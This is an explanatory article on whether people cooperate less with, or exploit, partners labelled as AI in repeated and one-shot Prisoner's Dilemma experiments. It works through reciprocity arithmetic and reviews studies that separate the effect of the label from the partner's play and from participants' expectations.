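# Whether people exploit a declared AI partner in repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games

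## The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and what counts as exploitation

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. A player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Economists and psychologists have long used the game to study cooperation when people are tempted to defect, and for more than fifty years some have replaced one of the players with a computer.

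In many of these experiments, people cooperate less once they know that their partner is a machine, often even though they expect it to cooperate. One explanation is that people may feel they owe a machine nothing. Another is that they think a machine, unlike a person, will keep cooperating with someone who defects, so defecting earns them more. The difference matters to anyone who builds such machines, because a reputation for retaliating should restore much of the missing cooperation if the second explanation is right, but much less if the first is.

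Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had people play an AI chatbot for these payoffs, in points, with the player's own payoff first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 30, 30 | 0, 37 |
| **Player defects** | 37, 0 | 17, 17 |

Economists label the four payoffs with letters. T is the temptation to defect on a cooperator (37), R the reward for mutual cooperation (30), P the punishment for mutual defection (17), and S the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector (0). Any game with T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting earns a player 7 more points than cooperating if the partner cooperates, and 17 more if the partner defects. It also lowers a cooperating partner's payoff by 30 points.

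### One round, a fixed number, or an open end

In a one-shot game, which is played only once, a player who cares only about points should defect. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone. Yet *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes cooperation in one-shot games as pervasive, both in the laboratory and outside it, and attributes it to players' beliefs about each other's altruism. People might withhold this cooperation from a machine partner.

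In theory, players who know the number of rounds should defect in every round, just as they would in a one-shot game. The last round is itself a one-shot game, so both players defect in it. That means neither can use it to reward or punish the other's choice in the round before, so they defect in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In practice, people cooperate for much of the game and stop near the end.

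In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021) asked participants in every round to estimate how likely their partner was to cooperate. One group played exactly eight rounds with each partner. The other group had a 7/8 chance of another round after each one, which also averages eight rounds. When both players had cooperated in all of the first seven rounds, participants put the chance that their partner would cooperate in round eight below 60% if they knew it was the last round, and above 95% if it might not be.

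The second of those groups was playing an indefinitely repeated game. A supergame is one full run of rounds against the same partner, and the continuation probability, d, is the chance of another round after each one. Anwar and Georgalos set d at 0.8, so their supergames lasted five rounds on average. Because no round is certain to be the last, a player always has possible future payoffs to protect. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) explains that cooperating can serve a player's own interest if the partner will cooperate next time only when the player cooperates now, and a next time is likely enough. People cooperate more in repeated games than in one-shot ones, and more still as d rises.

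Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two players who expect only defection from each other have no reason to cooperate, however long the game, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Whether a pair cooperates depends on what each player thinks the other's strategy is. A strategy is a complete plan for the supergame, covering what to do after anything the partner might have done. Four strategies come up often. Unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection make the same move every round, whatever the partner does. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects once, then defects in every later round.

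### Label, expected cooperation and believed reciprocity

In experiments with machine partners, the label is what the experimenter tells a participant about the partner's nature (human, bot or AI), and it may be false. A declared AI is a partner that the experimenter labels as an AI or that introduces itself as one. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, stress the difference between reacting to what an agent does and reacting to what one believes it is. An experimenter can separate these reactions by pairing people with humans or bots and telling some of them the truth about their partner and others a falsehood.

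Expected cooperation is how likely a person thinks the partner is to cooperate in the next round. Experimenters can ask for this estimate directly and pay for accurate answers.

Believed reciprocity is how much difference a person thinks their own move will make to the partner's next one:

r = Pr(partner cooperates next if I cooperate now) − Pr(partner cooperates next if I defect now)

At r = 1 the partner's cooperation depends entirely on mine, and at r = 0 it doesn't depend on mine at all. r can also be negative, if the partner is more likely to defect when I cooperate, but negative values play little part in what follows.

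The standard strategies show that expected cooperation and believed reciprocity are distinct. The last two columns of the table below give a player's expected earnings over a supergame with d = 0.8 and the payoffs above.

| Partner's strategy | Chance of cooperating in round one | r | Player cooperates throughout | Player defects throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperation | 1 | 0 | 150 | 185 |
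| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 150 | 105 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 until the player defects, then 0 | 150 | 105 |
| Unconditional defection | 0 | 0 | 0 | 85 |

Take someone who is certain of facing one of the first three. Ask how likely the partner is to cooperate in round one and the answer is 100% in each case. The profitable thing to do is nonetheless opposite: defect against the unconditional cooperator, cooperate with the other two. (Tit-for-tat and grim trigger differ only for a player who defects and then thinks better of it. Tit-for-tat takes that player back, and grim trigger never does.)

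Most measurements of belief capture only the first of these quantities. Aoyagi and colleagues asked participants to predict the partner's next move, and deliberately did not ask what the partner would have done if the participant had acted differently. They then inferred each participant's beliefs about the partner's whole strategy from how the predictions changed from round to round. This works, but it requires a statistical model and many rounds.

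In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) asked participants directly what they expected others to do. The 394 students each played 25 supergames against other students by picking one of ten strategies at the outset. In the first and last supergames, they also stated how likely they thought others were to pick each strategy. These answers provide both numbers, because the probabilities given for the strategies imply a probability of cooperation after a defection. The drawback is that participants have to think in terms of ready-made plans, which may not be how they would think when choosing round by round.

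### Exploitation and distrust

Exploitation means defecting while expecting the partner to cooperate, whereas distrust means defecting because one expects the partner to defect. The recorded move is the same, so only the player's expectation distinguishes the two. With the payoffs above, a distrustful player expects to earn 17 points by defecting and none by cooperating. An exploiter expects to earn 37 points by defecting instead of 30 by cooperating, which would leave the partner with none.

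Gill and Rosokha illustrate how hard it is to infer a player's motive from defection alone. Two of their participants might both defect in every round, one because she thinks the others will do the same, the other because she thinks they pick among the ten strategies at random. The first clearly defects out of distrust, but the second is harder to classify because a partner who picks a strategy at random may well cooperate, at least for a while.

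The definition of exploitation does not mention motive. It covers both the player who thinks points are wasted on a machine and the player who has worked out that the machine will never retaliate. This is a weakness for judging people, but it is useful here because the motive is in dispute.

Expectations also come in degrees, so someone who puts the chance of cooperation at 55% and then defects is not clearly showing either exploitation or distrust. Comparing groups partly solves this problem. If people facing an AI expect as much cooperation as people facing a human but defect more, distrust is a poor explanation of the difference. The difference could come from the AI label itself or, if another round follows, from different beliefs about whether the partner will reciprocate.

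### When defecting pays

How much reciprocity must a selfish player expect before cooperation is worthwhile? Suppose the partner cooperates in the first round and always cooperates after the player cooperates, but defects with probability r after the player defects. Suppose also that d is still 0.8.

A player who cooperates throughout earns 30 points a round for an average of five rounds, which makes 150.

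A player who defects throughout earns 37 in the first round. In each later round, the player earns 37 if the partner cooperates, which has probability 1 − r, and 17 if the partner defects, which has probability r, for an average of 37 − 20r. There are four later rounds on average, so the expected total is 37 + 4 × (37 − 20r), or 185 − 80r.

Cooperation does at least as well when 150 ≥ 185 − 80r, that is, when r is at least 0.4375. In letters:

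r ≥ (T − R) / (d × (T − P))

The numerator is what a player gains immediately by defecting. The denominator is what a persistent defector loses in the next round from the partner's retaliation, multiplied by the chance that there is a next round. A selfish player should defect against any partner who would forgive a defection more than about 56% of the time.

Defecting once and then cooperating earns 157 − 24r, which beats 150 only when r is below about 0.29, and in that range defecting throughout earns more. Alternating between the two moves earns less than steady defection at every value of r. So neither plan changes the break-even point.

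When r is 1, the continuation probability d must be at least (T − R)/(T − P) = 7/20 = 0.35. This is the textbook condition for grim trigger to sustain cooperation, and Anwar and Georgalos derive the same figure for their game. More generally, d times r must be at least 0.35. Even if the game were almost certain to continue after every round, a selfish player would cooperate only if the partner reacted often enough for r to be at least 0.35.

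Two participants can both be certain that their partner will cooperate in the first round and still play differently. One believes she is facing a person who would retaliate against a defection 80% of the time (r = 0.8). Defecting throughout would earn her 121, so she cooperates. The other believes he is facing an AI that would retaliate 30% of the time (r = 0.3). Defecting throughout would earn him 161, so he defects. An experimenter who asked them only "will it cooperate?" would get the same answer from both, and might well conclude from their different moves that the AI label had made him callous, even though he may have as much regard for machines as she has for people.

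The opposite mistake is also possible. A player might feel as bad each time they take advantage of a cooperator as if they had lost 7 points. For that player the temptation payoff is in effect 30, no more than the reward for cooperating, and cooperation is worthwhile even at r = 0. If the label "AI" removes the guilt, the same player will defect whenever r is below 0.4375, even though their beliefs about the partner haven't changed. Less guilt and a weaker belief that the partner will reciprocate both reduce cooperation, so researchers cannot tell from the size of the drop which one caused it.

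Lying about the partner's identity is therefore useful, but it does not settle the question by itself. If an experimenter holds the partner's play fixed and changes only the label, the label must cause any difference in cooperation, but it may do so through r. People who hear "machine" may feel less obliged to cooperate, or they may conclude that this partner will not retaliate, or both. To separate these explanations, the experimenter must either ask participants what the partner would do after a defection or use a partner whose way of responding they know.

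Varying how often a partner reciprocates is an old idea. Pool and Grofman's *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* reports an experiment in which 41 West German adolescents each played three 100-round games against a computer. The experimenters varied the probability that the computer would return the player's last move, to see whether players would respond to small changes as someone maximising points would. They controlled the computer's actual reciprocity, but participants' beliefs about it could differ, particularly in the first few rounds, when they had little evidence.

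The 0.4375 figure assumes a player who cares only about points and is sure that the partner will open with cooperation and never defect unprovoked. If the partner returns cooperation only nine times in ten, cooperating throughout beats defecting throughout only once r reaches about 0.49. Breitmoser (2012), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, notes that laboratory players start to cooperate predictably only at continuation probabilities substantially above the grim-trigger threshold. Anwar and Georgalos calculate two stricter thresholds for their own game, about 0.57 and 0.65, for cooperative equilibria in which players react only to the previous round and sometimes forgive. A continuation probability of 0.8 exceeds both, so low cooperation in such a game cannot be explained by a future too short to make cooperation worthwhile.

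This arithmetic doesn't apply to a one-shot game, because there is no next round for r to affect. If people cooperate less with a machine than with a human in a single round, while expecting the same behavior from both, r can't explain the difference unless they are carrying over habits from repeated interactions.

### The machine penalty

People's lower cooperation with machines than with humans is usually called the "machine penalty", a term from a review by Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024), *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. They found that people still cooperate with machines, but less than with humans, across several games. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), people cooperated with 49% of humans and 36% of machines. In a dictator game, where one player divides a sum as they please, people gave a human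 39% of it and a machine 16%. In a public good game, where players pay into a common pool, contributions fell from about 55% with humans to 40% with machines. Bonnefon and colleagues also judged that the penalty stays the same when the game repeats, though they warned that the machine's own strategy can confound the comparison.

Earlier reviews had found the same tendency but didn't use that name. March (2019), in *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 90 economics experiments with computer players, excluding those that deceived participants. A journal version, *Strategic interactions between humans and artificial intelligence*, followed in 2021. People generally acted more selfishly and more rationally with computers than with each other, and often learned to exploit them, even when the computer adapted to their play and they knew little about it beforehand. In the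 Prisoner's Dilemma, March reported that people cooperated far more with computers playing strategies like tit-for-tat than with computers that cooperated at a fixed rate. This is expected if people pay attention to r and can learn it from experience.

In *We and It*, Chugunova and Sele (2022) reviewed a broader set of 138 experiments from several disciplines. They too found that people behave more rationally towards automated agents and respond less emotionally and socially, though the agent's design may change this. In one experiment they discussed in the 2020 working paper, participants shared less with automated partners and felt less guilty about exploiting them.

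The descriptions "more rational" and "less emotional" fit both explanations. A player can be rational in defecting because the machine will never retaliate, or in taking the extra 7 points because they feel no guilt towards a machine. The one-shot results are more telling, because there is no later round in which the partner could retaliate. If people in those games expect as much cooperation from the machine as from a human, and still give less, something other than believed reciprocity must account for at least part of the penalty. One-shot games cannot show how much it accounts for when the rounds repeat.

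## What the AI label does when the partner's play is the same

Most comparisons between human and machine partners change both what participants believe about the partner and how the partner plays. The chatbot that Anwar and Georgalos used cooperated in the first round of at least nine supergames out of ten and rarely defected first. When participants could chat before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points more with this chatbot than with another person. They may still have been biased against AI, because the chatbot's generous play could have raised cooperation by more than the AI label lowered it.

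Researchers can separate the effect of the label from the effect of the partner's play by giving some participants a human partner and others a bot, and lying to some people in each group about which they have. The label's effect is the difference between people who had the same kind of partner but heard different labels. Comparing people who heard the same label but had different kinds of partner shows the effect of the play.

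The experimenter fixes the partner's strategy, but the partner's moves can still depend on what the participant does. Suppose the word "bot" makes a participant defect in round two. A responsive partner may then defect in round three, and from that point the participant has a different game from someone who cooperated with an identical partner. Over a long supergame, the measured effect of the label includes everything that follows from its first effects, so the early rounds give the cleanest evidence.

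### Four groups, two of them deceived

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, ran this design with 698 people from Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each played at least 50 rounds with one partner. The bots ran S++, a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection. The researchers chose it partly because it can learn to play well within a few rounds, whereas many learning algorithms need thousands. These were the numbers of participants in each group:

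| | Heard "human" | Heard "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner was human** | 170 | 180 |
| **Partner was S++** | 160 | 188 |

Across both labels, participants cooperated in 46% of rounds with actual bots and 41% with actual humans. About half of the people in each group were told their partner was a bot, so the 5-point difference mostly reflects how the partners played. Cooperation between humans fell over the 50 rounds, while the S++ bots kept their partners' cooperation roughly level.

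The label had the opposite effect, and a larger one. S++ did about 10 points worse when participants were told it was a bot, which erased its advantage and left it doing worse than a human whom participants knew to be human. The disclosed bot caught up only late in the game, because the human partners had lost so much cooperation by then.

People also cooperated less with a human whom they took for a bot. That is a telling result, because these participants faced ordinary human play and still gave less, so the penalty does not depend on the partner playing like a machine. (If both members of a pair thought they were playing a bot, each one's reluctance would have fed the other's, so the size of this gap is harder to interpret than its direction.)

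A similar loop operated with the real bots. S++ has an aspiration level, which is the payoff it expects. It starts at 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation. S++ keeps its current strategy as long as it earns at least its aspiration level, and starts exploring others if it earns less. The lower the level falls, the less likely S++ is to attempt mutual cooperation. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that the level fell over the course of games with people, and fell further when those people knew they were playing a bot. The level stayed much higher in simulated games between two copies of S++.

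So the label changed the bot's behavior without changing its program. When people defected against a partner labeled a bot, it became less likely to attempt cooperation, which gave them more reason to defect. Some of the 10 points probably come from this loop and not from what people felt or believed at the start.

The researchers also tried to reduce the bias by telling another 190 participants that their partner was a bot and that, according to the data, people do better if they treat the bot like a human. These participants behaved essentially the same as those told only that it was a bot.

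This failure is less informative than it looks. The advice seems to have been sound, since people who cooperated more with bots also earned more (correlation 0.58). But it didn't explain why treating the bot like a human would raise earnings, and in particular didn't mention that S++ punishes prolonged defection. Someone who thought the bot would cooperate regardless could find the advice implausible and keep defecting. Telling people how S++ responds to defection would have better tested whether beliefs about retaliation explained the gap.

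### A gap that opens after the first round

The partner had little time to react in the first three rounds, so Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues analysed each round separately. For rounds two and three, they adjusted for how often the partner had cooperated so far. A positive coefficient in the table means people cooperated more with a partner they believed to be human. The last column converts the coefficients into percentages, assuming the usual logistic form for such regressions.

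| Round | Coefficient for "human" label | Standard error | Cooperation with a "human" if it is 50% with a "bot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 53% |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 62% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 60% |

The AI label reduced cooperation by a statistically significant amount in rounds two and three but not in round one. People cooperated less with a supposed bot whatever its previous moves, even when it had cooperated both times. The partner's conduct still mattered more than the label. In round two, the coefficient for the partner's cooperation in round one was 0.98, about twice the size of the label's.

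Taken at face value, neither of the main explanations of the machine penalty easily accounts for this pattern. If people feel less guilt about taking advantage of a machine, they should defect more in round one, since they already know the partner is a machine. Believed reciprocity, which is how much people think their own move affects the partner's next one, has the same problem. Someone who starts out convinced that a bot will never retaliate has no reason to wait a round before exploiting it.

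One explanation that would fit is that the label changes how people interpret the partner's first move. When a person cooperates, it looks like an offer that might be withdrawn. When a bot does, a participant may conclude that it is programmed to cooperate and will do so again whatever happens. A bot's defection may look just as fixed, so trying to coax it back to cooperation seems pointless. On this account, people start out equally hopeful about both partners, but the same evidence then leads them to expect less reciprocity from the bot.

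Guilt could also produce this delay, without any difference in beliefs about retaliation. Perhaps people feel that they owe something to a person who has just cooperated with them, but feel no such debt to a program. In round one nobody has cooperated yet, so people would not feel indebted to either kind of partner.

A third possibility is that people are more curious about how a program works than about how a stranger on the internet behaves. In a game of at least 50 rounds, one defection to test the partner has little effect on a player's total payoff.

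The label's effect may not have been delayed. The 95% confidence interval for the round-one coefficient runs from about −0.16 to 0.42, so the true effect in round one could have been almost as large as the round-two estimate. The two coefficients differ by 0.34, with a standard error of about 0.22 if the estimates are independent. They aren't fully independent, because the same people made both choices, but the evidence that the label mattered more in round two is weak.

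There is better evidence that the gap persists. The researchers detected no change in the label's effect over the 50 rounds. This seems to count against explaining the gap by beliefs alone. If people defected because they wrongly thought that bots don't retaliate, dozens of rounds with a bot that does should have taught them otherwise.

That argument has some force, but S++ was not an ideal partner to learn from. It tentatively forgives lapses, so a participant who tried a single defection might well have got away with it and felt vindicated. A participant stuck in mutual defection would never find out what steady cooperation would have brought. Wrong beliefs can last a long time when acting on them keeps people from seeing the evidence against them.

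Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues did not ask participants what they expected the partner to do, either in general or after a defection, so the experiment cannot show which of these explanations is right.

### One language model under three names

The bots of 2019 could not hold a conversation, so "bot" may mean something different to people who now use ChatGPT every day. *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Wang and Hui, 2025) recruited 30 people aged 18 to 29, of whom 23 used applications based on large language models (LLMs) almost daily. Each played 50 rounds against each of three opponents, described as a human, a rule-based AI and an LLM. All three were actually GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, which the researchers had instructed to maximise its own score.

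Participants chose by pointing at one of two cards. A researcher typed the choice into a laptop and read out the opponent's choice. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 point if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 points and the cooperator got 0.

These were the average cooperation rates. The figures for men and women follow from the averages and differences that Jiang and colleagues report.

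| What participants heard | All 30 | 15 men | 15 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 54.0% | 58% | 50% |
| Rule-based AI | 47.5% | 42% | 53% |
| LLM | 47.7% | 51% | 44% |

Overall, people cooperated about 6 percentage points less with either kind of AI than with the supposed human (p = 0.026 for the rule-based AI and p = 0.029 for the LLM). Cooperation did not differ significantly between the two AI labels (p = 0.96). The effect is in the same direction as in the 2019 experiment, but a little over half as large.

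These figures call for caution because both p-values are for single comparisons, and a simple correction for making three comparisons would raise them to about 0.08 and 0.09. The difference between men and women was statistically much stronger (p < 0.001). Men cooperated 16 points less with the rule-based AI than with the human, whereas women cooperated slightly more with it. Women cooperated least with the LLM. With 15 people in each column, these results are too limited to support a theory, although O'Grady had earlier found, in *Attribution of Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, that men cooperated more with a partner they believed to be human than with one they thought was a machine.

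Having every participant play under all three labels was sensible with so few people. Some people cooperate much more than others, and comparing each person with themselves removes that source of noise. But seeing all three labels makes it fairly obvious to participants that the experiment is about how people treat different kinds of opponent. Participants also carry what they learn in one game into the next. Jiang and colleagues describe the games in the order human, rule-based AI, LLM. If everyone played them in that order, some of the lower cooperation with the AIs could be due to fatigue or learning. In a pilot, eight people played four games in one sitting and grew so bored that they stopped varying their choices, so the researchers moved the final game, against a real person, to a separate session.

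The researchers also described each AI to participants instead of only labelling it. They said the rule-based AI was predictable because it followed rules written by expert programmers, but they did not reveal the rules. They described the LLM as an ordinary ChatGPT model without special training for the game. A participant who tried to work out the rule-based AI's rules was therefore responding reasonably to its description.

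In interviews afterwards, several participants said that they defected earlier against the rule-based AI to see how it would punish them, and then adapted. One was confident they could work out its pattern. Participants were warier with the LLM. One avoided defecting lightly for fear that the model would mark them as a traitor and be hard to win back, and another hoped that cooperating would make it more cooperative. Most said that they aimed for long-term cooperation with the supposed human because the other person would want the money too.

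These remarks suggest that people expect quite different responses from different machines, and that "machine" may be too broad a category. They also make probing a plausible explanation for a gap that opens after the first round. But people are not always good at explaining their own choices, and the interviews don't fit the averages very well. If fear of retaliation kept people from exploiting the LLM but not the rule-based AI, they should have cooperated more with the LLM. They did early on, but cooperation with the LLM dropped sharply after about round 15, and over all 50 rounds it was no higher than with the rule-based AI.

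The payoffs made probing attractive. Consider a selfish player far from the last round, whose partner always returns cooperation but punishes a defection in the next round with probability r. Cooperating throughout earns 3 points a round. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5 points in one round and 3 × (1 − r) in the next, or 4 − 1.5r on average, which is more than 3 unless r is at least two thirds. A selfish player who expected the partner to let more than a third of defections pass should not cooperate steadily. If players' expectations differed modestly depending on whether the partner was labeled an AI, their cooperation could differ modestly too.

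GPT-4 Turbo, like S++, could react to what participants did, so its moves may have differed across the three labels even though the model was the same. A participant who tested the "rule-based AI" with an early defection, for instance, may have provoked harsher play. Jiang and colleagues found that participants were more willing to resume cooperation after a breakdown when they believed the opponent was human. The 2019 experiment similarly found less cooperation with supposed bots after a defection. Such reluctance would prolong any breakdown in cooperation with a supposed machine.

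### When nobody can single out the machine

An AI label does not always lower cooperation. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put one bot into groups with three people and labelled it either human or AI. The groups played ten rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every member received 100 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally among all four. Each token contributed therefore returned 0.375 tokens to the contributor but 1.5 to the group as a whole.

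The bot always contributed everything, always contributed nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round. Among the 236 participants in the final sample, contributions under the two labels differed by 0.4 tokens on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.75 tokens lower with the AI to 2.95 tokens higher. Mutzner and colleagues concluded that any effect of the label was smaller than 5 tokens. They had not planned this equivalence test in advance, but the interval excludes a drop close to the 15 points that Bonnefon and colleagues reported for public goods contributions in their review.

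Forty-four participants said afterwards that they had at some point doubted whether the group was as described. Without them, the estimated difference was about 3 tokens in favor of the human label, still well within the range of chance.

The label most likely didn't matter here because participants saw only the group's total contribution and never the bot's own. They didn't respond significantly differently to a bot that gave everything than to one that gave nothing, so it is not surprising that they didn't respond to its label either. They also could not exploit the AI without taking from two humans, and they could not tell whether it had retaliated. Both explanations of the machine penalty predict little or no effect in such a game, so the result doesn't favor either.

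The two-player results have limits when applied to groups. Mutzner and colleagues point out that other researchers found a machine penalty in groups when participants believed all their partners were machines. A group with one AI and several people seems to be a different situation.

Labels may also matter less when the partner's intentions are plain, because people have less need to infer them from the label. Kiesler, Sproull and Waters (1996) had people play the Prisoner's Dilemma with other people and with human-like computers. According to Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, people broke promises to a computer more easily than promises to a person. A later experiment, *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2022), found no such contrast. When the partner proposed cooperation and then kept to it, about 60% to 80% of participants proposed, promised and chose cooperation too, whether the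 partner was a human or an AI, even though they could have exploited the partner's reliability.

### A single round with ChatGPT

Players can't retaliate in a one-shot game. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play five games, including a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which ChatGPT sometimes decided on behalf of another participant. Mutual cooperation paid each player 5 units, and mutual defection paid each 3. If only one player defected, the defector got 8 and the cooperator 1.

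In most treatments, participants made two choices for each game, one in case a human made the partner's decision and one in case ChatGPT did. They received no feedback between games, so their choices could not be influenced by the partner's past behavior or by how they expected the partner to react later. ChatGPT always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but participants could not learn this.

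Participants cooperated 49% of the time with ChatGPT and 56% with a human. (The preprint, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), reported 57% with a human.) This 7-point gap is about half the 13-point gap that Karpus and colleagues found in their one-shot game, but with so many participants it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly half of the participants had used ChatGPT before, but this experience did not significantly reduce the losses from people's reactions to the AI across the five games.

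Asking people for both choices side by side may have exaggerated the difference, since it invites them to consider whether a human and an AI deserve different treatment. But a person would receive the AI's earnings, which might have made people kinder to it than they would be to an AI whose earnings went to no one.

In the remaining treatments, participants could not tell whether the partner had handed the decision to ChatGPT, and made one choice for both cases. They behaved much as they did towards a known human. Dvorak and colleagues combined the decisions in all five games into an index of how much those decisions contributed to payoffs. The index was 0.69 for decisions about humans, 0.65 for decisions about the AI and 0.71 when the partner was unknown.

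Participants expected others to delegate often to an AI, and people did delegate 41% of their decisions when they could do so secretly. If participants had averaged their reactions to a human and an AI in that proportion, the index would have been about 0.67. Apparently, people become less cooperative when they are told that their partner is definitely an AI, but not when there is only a substantial chance of it. Laws that require disclosure could therefore reduce cooperation with AI partners.

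Dvorak and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to repeated games, in which people could correct their misconceptions about the AI. Retaliation can't explain the gap in one-shot games, which leaves two possible explanations, and participants' questionnaire answers support both. The first is distrust, since participants rated AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than humans (2.08 against 2.25 on scales from 0 to 4). The second is that they cared less about equality when an AI made the other person's decision (2.99 against 3.26 on the same scales), which would make them more willing to exploit it even if they expected it to cooperate.

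## Distrust or exploitation: what people expect the machine to do

To tell distrust from exploitation, researchers have to ask people what they expect the partner to do. Karpus and colleagues ran nine experiments with 1,975 people from Mechanical Turk. Each person played a single game once, with either another participant or an AI. In eight of the nine experiments, participants also predicted their partner's move.

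The researchers tested two hypotheses. The first was distrust: people expect an AI to be more selfish than a human, so they defect to protect themselves. This seemed plausible because people often mistrust forecasting algorithms, even after seeing them outperform human forecasters. The second was "algorithm exploitation", in which people expect as much cooperation from an AI as from a human but are more willing to take advantage of it.

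Karpus and colleagues did not deceive the participants. They first recorded how often people cooperated with each other in each game, then programmed the AI to cooperate at the same rate. In the main experiments, they told participants that developers were making the AI sensitive to the outcomes of its decisions, much as people are. That description may have encouraged people to expect human-like play.

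Participants said which move they expected from their partner and how confident they were, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. They earned nothing for correct predictions because the researchers worried that payment would tempt people to hedge. A player who cooperated could predict defection to earn something even if the partner defected.

### Games in which the two motives lead to different moves

In the Trust game, the first player can end the game at once, leaving both players with 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with nothing for the first player. The first player may stop out of distrust but has no way to exploit the partner. Because the second player chooses after the partner has already cooperated, distrust cannot explain a decision to take the 100 points.

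In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players earned 70 points each if both cooperated and 30 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 100 and the cooperator 0. Chicken had similar payoffs, except that players earned nothing if both defected, and a player who cooperated with a defector earned 20. A Chicken player who expects defection therefore earns more by cooperating, so distrust of AI would make people cooperate more with it.

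In the Stag Hunt, two players who both cooperate get 100 points each, a defector gets 50 whatever the partner does, and a lone cooperator gets nothing. A player loses 50 points by defecting on a cooperator, so the only selfish reason to defect is distrust.

| Game and role | Points if the partner cooperates (cooperating / defecting) | Expected cooperation (human / AI) | Actual cooperation (human / AI) |
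|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 70 / 30 | 56% / 55% | 74% / 78% |
| Trust, second player | 70 / 100 | 79% / 83% | 75% / 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 70 / 100 | 59% / 52% | 49% / 36% |
| Chicken | 70 / 100 | 67% / 70% | 69% / 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 100 / 50 | 78% / 79% | 86% / 80% |

People cooperated significantly less with the AI in the three rows where defecting on a cooperator earns more than cooperating, but not in the other two. Their expectations of humans and AIs did not differ significantly in any row.

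The second players in the Trust game provide the most convincing evidence. Of the 73 whose human partner had trusted them, 55 repaid that trust, compared with only 26 of the 77 whose AI partner had trusted them. Distrust cannot explain this gap of more than 40 percentage points, because the partner had already cooperated.

Behavior in the Stag Hunt is evidence against the idea that people just like to beat machines. Participants could outscore the AI by defecting on it and giving up 50 points, but few did. They did show slight distrust of the AI in this game. Among those who expected cooperation, 98% cooperated with a human and 91% with an AI (one-tailed p = 0.038). Karpus and colleagues attribute this difference to participants being less sure of their predictions about the AI.

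The first player in the Trust game may cooperate out of self-interest, since they gain if the second player repays them. The second player might therefore feel that they owe nothing in return. To remove this excuse, the researchers designed a game called Reciprocity. The human participant decides whether to start, and the partner then decides whether to continue. Continuing risks a loss for the partner and cannot earn them more than stopping would. If the partner continues, the participant chooses between $1 each and $2 for themselves with nothing for the partner.

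About as many participants started the game with an AI (91%) as with a human (86%), which suggests they expected similar kindness from both. At the last step, 21 of 49 (43%) shared the money with a human who had been kind to them, but only 11 of 51 (22%) did so with an AI.

Four of the nine experiments repeated the Trust and Chicken games with different descriptions of the AI. People still exploited it in the Trust game, but they cooperated more than before in Chicken. Karpus and colleagues attribute this increase partly to weaker exploitation and partly to people being more cautious and cooperative during the COVID-19 pandemic.

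### Splitting the gap in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma counts show how much of the 13-point gap comes from what people expected and how much comes from how they acted on those expectations.

| Participant's prediction and move | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cooperation and cooperated | 42 | 28 |
| Expected cooperation and defected | 17 | 24 |
| Expected defection and cooperated | 7 | 8 |
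| Expected defection and defected | 34 | 41 |
| **Total** | **100** | **101** |

Among people who expected their partner to defect, about one in six cooperated, whether the partner was labeled human (7 of 41) or AI (8 of 49). Among those who expected their partner to cooperate, 42 of 59 (71%) cooperated with a human but only 28 of 52 (54%) with an AI.

Now imagine that the people facing an AI had kept their own expectations but acted on them as the people facing a human did. Of the 51% who expected cooperation, 71% would have cooperated, and of the other 49%, 17% would have. Together that makes 45%. So lower expectations take cooperation from 49% to 45%, a loss of about 4 points. The remaining 9 points, from 45% down to the actual 36%, come from people treating the AI worse than a human while expecting the same of it. (Making the two changes in the opposite order gives about 3 points and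 10.)

In the table, the number of people who expected defection and defected rose by 7, as did the number who exploited the partner. These equal increases may make distrust look more important than it was, because some of the people who distrusted the AI would have defected even if they had expected it to cooperate. Among people who expected a human partner to cooperate, 29% still defected.

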